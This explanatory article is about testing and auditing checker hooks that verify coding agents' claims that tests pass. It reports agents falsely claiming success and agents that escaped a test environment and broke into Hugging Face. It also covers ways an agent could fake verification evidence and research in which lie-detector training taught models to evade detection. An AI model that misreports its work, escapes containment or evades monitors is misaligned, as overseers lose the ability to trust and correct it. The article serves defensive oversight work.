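|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model finds a comment in the code unclear | 22% | 2 | 0.4 | Log it |
| A model suspects that two-digit years fail | 22% | 60 | 13 | Show the answer with a caveat |
| `test_leap_day` fails | 80% | 60 | 48 | Send it back to the agent and disclose the revision |
| A model suspects that a planned release would give customers wrong dates | 22% | 600 | 132 | Block the release and ask a person |

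The caveat in the second row is worth the user's attention because checking and any repair would take her about 7 minutes on average, less than the expected loss of 13 minutes. The last flag is probably a false alarm, but asking a person takes little time compared with 132 minutes. Automatic revision would be a poor response to that flag because it would break working code more often than it fixed faulty code. This block also has to happen before the release command runs.

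Setting such a policy from past results can still lower accuracy. For each of 82 combinations of model and task, Zhang recorded a choice between keeping the first answer, always revising and revising selectively. In 10 of them, the chosen policy was less accurate than keeping every first answer.

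## Testing the hook and recording what it changed

The best action for a flagged answer depends on how often the checker misses errors, how often it raises false alarms and how often revision works. The rates used so far came from other people's agents, so a designer has to measure them on the agent and checker that users will get. The designer also has to test the connection between the hook and the harness, because a good checker is useless if its script never starts or its warning never appears on the screen.

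### Planting errors before release

To count missed errors, the designer needs drafts with known errors, and can make them by spoiling finished jobs that a person has confirmed. For the date parser, the designer could break the leap-year rule so that `test_leap_day` fails, delete the test run from the command record, or break the handling of two-digit years, which none of the 42 tests covers. The report stays the same each time: "I fixed the date parser and all tests pass." The designer then runs each spoiled job through the whole hook and counts the verdicts.

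If a checker misses a share *m* of errors, the chance that it catches all *n* planted errors is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 5% and 59 errors, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. A checker that misses 5% or more of errors would therefore catch all 59 less than one time in 20, so a designer whose checker catches them all can claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%. With 58 errors the chance is 5.1%, which is slightly too high to support that claim.

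| Miss rate to rule out | Planted errors needed if the checker catches all | Planted errors needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Before the test, the designer has to choose how many errors to include and how many misses to allow. Adding errors after a miss until the result looks good makes the 95% figure false. Requiring the checker to catch all 59 errors also rejects many good checkers, since one that misses only 1% of errors has a 55% chance of passing. With 93 errors and one permitted miss, its chance rises to 76%.

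Most checkers that rely on a model won't come close to catching all 59. At the average detection rate that Luo and colleagues measured, a checker would miss about 23. The test still estimates the miss rate, which the designer needs to choose an action.

The arithmetic assumes that the planted errors resemble the ones the agent really makes, but planted errors may be easier to find. The models in Tsui's experiments caught few of the mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, so real mistakes from the agent's past work are worth including. Fifty-nine variations on one broken leap-year rule would mostly test whether the checker can find that fault. If the designer repairs the checker after a miss, the next test needs new errors.

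Measuring the false alarm rate requires a separate set of correct answers, including unusual ones, such as an answer from a job in which the agent ran `make test` instead of `pytest`. Five false alarms in 50 correct answers are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 21%, while 20 in 200 narrow the range to about 7% to 15%. Even within the narrower range, the share of warnings that are right would vary from 31% to 49% if the agent is right 90% of the time and the checker detects 60% of errors.

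A recorded failure makes a good extra test. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the activity of agents that had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, OpenAI's expanded monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had reached Hugging Face. This is good evidence that the new system would have caught this incident, but weak evidence about the next one, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it expanded the system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists its other tests, which include simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic.

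If the hook escalates to a person, the test should continue until somebody responds, because measuring only the time to the alert doesn't show whether anyone reads it. In an incident in September, OpenAI's monitoring took no more than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet, and a responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

### Hooks that fail without looking broken

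A hook that never runs produces no warnings, so it can look the same as a hook whose checker finds nothing wrong. Anthropic describes a test for a Claude Code hook that runs before a tool call. The designer configures the hook without creating its script, then asks the agent to run a harmless command, such as `ls`. If the hook is set to block on failure, Claude Code refuses the command. Otherwise the command runs, as every command would if someone had mistyped the script's path. Anthropic advises designers to check the transcript on the first run for an error notice, which indicates a problem with the hook.

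A Stop hook fails open whatever its settings, so the test checks whether anyone notices that a verdict is missing. The designer removes the script and lets the agent finish a turn with a false report. A missing script can't record that it didn't run, so a separate program has to compare the number of finished turns with the number of recorded verdicts.

Several ordinary settings in Claude Code can also stop a hook from running or make it check the wrong thing:

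- Cloud sessions don't read the settings file in the developer's home folder, so a hook defined there runs only on her own computer.
- A company can restrict Claude Code to hooks that its administrators manage, which blocks the ones in a project's settings.
- A hook set to run on `mcp__memory`, a server that offers the agent several tools, matches none of them. The pattern has to be `mcp__memory__.*`.
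- When the agent moves to a worktree, a second working copy of the project, the variable `CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR` still points to the first copy.

The worktree problem is the hardest to spot. If the agent is working in a worktree, a hook that runs the tests in the `CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR` folder will test code the agent never touched. All 42 tests may really pass, but on the wrong files. The script can find the right copy using the `cwd` field in the hook's input, which gives the agent's current folder.

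Updates can disable a hook that used to work. Anthropic's change log describes a fix to how Claude Code matches tool names with hyphens. Before the fix, a hook set to run on `mcp__brave-search` also ran on longer names that contained that text. Afterwards it needed an exact match, so a hook that had covered every tool on that server would no longer run on any of them. Running a short set of planted errors after each update would reveal the change.

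Sometimes the check runs but its result has no effect. Users of Cursor, an AI code editor, have reported such problems. The forum thread *[REGRESSION] Hook response fields user_message / agent_message still ignored in Windows v2.0.77* reports that Cursor ignores the text a hook returns for the user and the agent. One user added in December 2025 that the editor now showed a hook as called although its code never ran and no error appeared. In *Stop hook followup_message not captured on Windows*, a user's hook ran and printed valid output, but Cursor's log recorded an empty result. A reply called this a known issue on Windows but also asked for the script in case the fault was there.

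Claude Code has a documented version of the same risk, since some events discard `systemMessage` or deliver it elsewhere. The developer may therefore not see a warning even when the log shows that the hook returned it. To check, someone has to plant an error and see whether the warning appears in the terminal and in every other interface that users have.

### Evidence that the agent can write itself

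A hook can run correctly and still accept worthless evidence. In *Stop Claude Code from lying about completion*, Ian published a Stop hook after his agent kept reporting that all tests passed on code that then failed in production. If the agent has changed files, the hook blocks it from stopping unless a log contains two lines from the last five minutes, one describing a check and one containing the word "VERIFIED". The agent writes both lines itself, and the hook's error message gives it the commands to do so.

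The script doesn't compare those lines with a test run. The hook would accept the sample entry in the error message, which reads "ran npm test, 3 failures", followed by a "VERIFIED" line. To avoid an endless loop, the script lets the agent stop if it has already blocked the agent once, so a second attempt succeeds even with an empty log. The script also looks for changes with `git diff`, so it misses work the agent has already committed.

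Ian writes that the hook eliminated false reports of passing tests across 14 projects over six months. He gives no counts, and he sells a set of hooks that includes this one. The hook could still help, because a blocked agent gets a reminder and may then run the tests, but the log looks the same whether or not the agent runs them.

In *Checkbox theater*, Rojas describes a similar problem with an agent that reviewed documentation. The agent reported a clean style scan, but he found three violations on his next reading. His scripts now write the results to a file, with the number of hits, the time and the identifier of the commit (the exact version of the text) they scanned. Before the agent can post its review on GitHub, a hook in Cursor checks that the file exists and matches the latest commit. If the text has changed since the scan, the hook blocks the review and the agent has to run the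 scan again.

The file that the hook checks is much better evidence about the scans than a statement from the agent. However, the hook checks the file's contents, not who wrote it, and an agent that can run shell commands could probably create the file itself. Rojas therefore overstates the case when he argues that the agent can no longer lie about the scans. The refusal message also mentions that an environment variable bypasses the check, and it would be better to omit this because the agent reads the message.

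| Evidence for "all tests pass" | Who produces it | What it takes to fake |
|---|---|---|
| A "VERIFIED" line in a log | The agent | One command that writes the line |
| A result file for the current commit | A script that the agent starts | Editing or inventing the file |
| The result of tests that the hook runs | The hook | Changing the tests or their settings |
| The result of tests from a protected copy | A separate test server | Code that passes the tests without working |

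For most projects, the hook probably only needs to run the tests itself and check whether the agent has changed them. A separate server is worth the trouble if a false pass could release code to customers.

### Auditing answers after release

Users' requests will differ from the planted cases, so measurement has to continue after release. Reviewers should examine a random sample of passed answers as well as flagged ones, without knowing the verdicts, which might influence them.

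The 1,000-answer example shows how large the sample has to be. The checker passed 851 answers and correctly flagged 61 wrong ones. If reviewers examine 100 of the passes and find five errors, the true share of errors among passes could be from about 2% to 11%, which means between 18 and 95 missed errors. The detection rate could therefore be between 39% and 77%. If the product produces many more answers and reviewers find 20 errors in 400 passes, the range for the detection rate narrows to between 49% and 69%.

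Audits are slow, so the designer also needs figures that the software can collect every day. The simplest is the flag rate, the share of answers in which the checker reports an error. The next table shows how various changes would affect the flag rate in the same example.

| What changed | Flag rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.9% |
| The agent improves from 90% to 95% right | 12.3% |
| The checker starts to miss half of the errors it used to catch | 11.8% |
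| The hook stops running | 0% |

A hook that has stopped working is easy to recognise, because at the normal flag rate, 50 answers in a row would go unflagged by chance only about 3 times in 10,000. But the flag rate falls by almost the same amount whether the agent improves or the checker gets worse. To tell which has happened, the designer can send a few answers with planted errors through the live hook every day, marked so that they never reach a user.

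The revision rate, the share of answers that the agent changes after a verdict, can reveal other faults. If the revision rate falls while the flag rate holds steady, the verdicts may no longer be reaching the agent, or the agent may have started disputing them. A sudden rise in revisions that change the report but no files is also a bad sign.

Neither rate shows whether revision improves answers. To find out, reviewers have to judge both the saved draft and the final answer for a sample of revised answers, ideally without knowing which came first. Under the assumptions in the earlier example, 100 revised answers would include about 20 repairs and 12 reversals, where a reversal is a correct draft that revision made wrong. If reversals outnumber repairs, the designer should switch from revising to showing the verdict. A team can also collect this data before release by having the hook write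 revisions in the background while users still get the first draft.

Rojas keeps a list of errors that his checks missed. After each review, he looks through human reviewers' comments for problems that an automatic check could have caught. Each one goes on the list as "open", and the agent gets a reminder to look for it next time. Once a script can detect the problem, he changes its status to "mechanized". He still has to prompt the agent to go through the comments, so the list depends on him remembering to do that. Each error on the list would also be a good one to plant in the next test.

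### What to record for each answer

Audits and complaints are possible only if the harness has kept both what the agent first wrote and what the user finally read. The table shows a record for the date parser after a successful disclosed revision.

| Field | Entry | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Request and draft | The developer's request, and "I fixed the date parser and all tests pass." | Judging whether the draft was right |
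| Versions | The agent's model and prompt, and the checker's model, prompt or script | Telling a change in the agent from a change in the checker |
| Evidence | The commit, the test command, the time and the output | Repeating the check |
| Verdict | Error found: no test run in the record, and `test_leap_day` fails | Counting misses and false alarms |
| Action | Returned to the agent once, then passed | Measuring repairs |
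| Text shown | "I fixed the date parser. All 42 tests pass.", with the correction note | Finding reversals and answering complaints |

An ordinary transcript won't always contain the text the user saw, because Claude Code keeps the model's original when a hook changes the lines on the screen. The record also needs an entry whenever the checker breaks or doesn't run, or those answers will later be counted as passes.

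The agent shouldn't be able to edit the record. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its guidelines for training its most capable models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend keeping agents' transcripts in tamper-proof storage, such as accounts that allow data to be written only once, so that investigators can rely on them. The guidelines don't cover deployed products, but the same reason applies to them. If the log is in the project folder, like Ian's, the agent could edit it.

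Keeping these records creates a privacy risk, and the withheld drafts are the worst part of it. The hook may have withheld a draft because it contained a password, another customer's address or dangerous instructions, and storing the draft preserves the text that the designer didn't want anyone to see. The user may not know the draft exists, in which case she can't ask the company to delete it.

Write-once storage makes this harder because nobody can delete a user's data from it early. One solution is to keep the verdicts, versions and times there and put the text in a separate store that permits deletion. The harness could also delete the text of most passes once users have had time to complain. If reviewers audit 100 of the 851 passes in the example, the text of the other 751 has little further use.

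Different people need different parts of the record. The developer should normally be able to read her own drafts and their verdicts. A reviewer needs the full record of the cases assigned to her. Someone improving the checker can usually work from the audited sample with names and passwords removed. The agent shouldn't have access to the results of hidden tests.

The company also has to control where hooks send the text. Claude Code's HTTP hooks post the details of an event to a web address, and for a Stop hook those details include the agent's answer. An administrator can limit the addresses with the `allowedHttpHookUrls` setting.

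### Training a model on the verdicts

After a few months, the record may contain thousands of rejected drafts, each paired with a revision that passed. Developers train models on pairs like these, with the better answer labeled. Training on them could make the agent more honest, but it could also teach the agent which false reports the checker accepts.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested whether training with a lie detector makes a model honest or teaches it to evade the detector. They built about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply to the same question. In one example, a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened with a company's app. The model's instructions mention that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive reply denies any incident.

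The experiment worked like this:

1. The researchers trained a lie detector on 5% of the examples. It looked for signs of deception in the model's internal activity, not in the wording alone.
2. They used the detector to label the rest, simulating a reviewer who prefers a pleasing lie unless the detector exposes it. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1.
3. They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on those labels and measured how often the results were deceptive.

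With these points, a lie chosen at random scores lower on average than the truth once the detector catches more than a third of lies. But if a model in training finds a kind of lie that the detector misses, it gets 2 points every time it tells one.

Some models found such lies. Deception rates exceeded 85% in some settings under GRPO, a training method in which the model writes new answers and gets a score for each. GRPO also produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies or when a strong penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. Another method, DPO, trains the model on fixed pairs of answers, which gives it less chance to experiment. DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

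Cundy and Gleave could also raise the detection rate from about 35% to 99.8% by accepting a false alarm rate of up to 25%. A designer might reject that rate in a live product but accept it when choosing training data, where no user has to read the false alarms.

The experiment used small models and simulated reviewers, so its thresholds won't transfer directly to a coding agent, but the incentive probably will. A user who doesn't know about the failing test may well prefer "all tests pass" to "41 of 42 tests pass". A team that trains on verdicts should use results from the test runner where it can, and keep a second checker and a set of planted errors out of the training. If the main checker's flag rate falls after training and the second checker's doesn't, the agent has probably learned to avoid being flagged by the main checker.

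Training is even riskier if the checker judges the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Monitors read this text because a model that plans to skip the tests may write that down. If training penalises such sentences, the model may stop writing them and still skip the tests. OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend that automated graders, the programs that score a model during reinforcement learning, have no access to the chain of thought. They do recommend penalising attempts to cheat the tests, so a verdict on the agent's actions can still affect its score.

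Companies have broken this rule by accident. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that graders had scored chains of thought in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, despite a policy against it. OpenAI discovered this only with a new automated detection system. The company found no clear evidence that the grading made the models harder to monitor, but couldn't rule out effects that are less easily measured. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with the analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

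A similar technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function for Claude Mythos, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. A written rule against training on part of the record is therefore not enough, so the training software should be unable to read the excluded fields.

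Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) found in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that a model's chain of thought can become misleading even without any pressure on it. Their partial remedy was to reward the model when its reasoning carried more information about its output. This prevented the problem in several environments, even when they trained the model against a monitor.

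*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that later training substantially restored the usefulness of the chain of thought in models where training against a monitor had reduced it. The method uses neither a monitor's verdicts nor labels for bad behaviour, so the model has no particular monitor to evade. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now measures monitorability during training and again before deployment. A team that trains its own agent could do the same by checking, after each round of training, whether a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning still catches as many of the team's planted errors.
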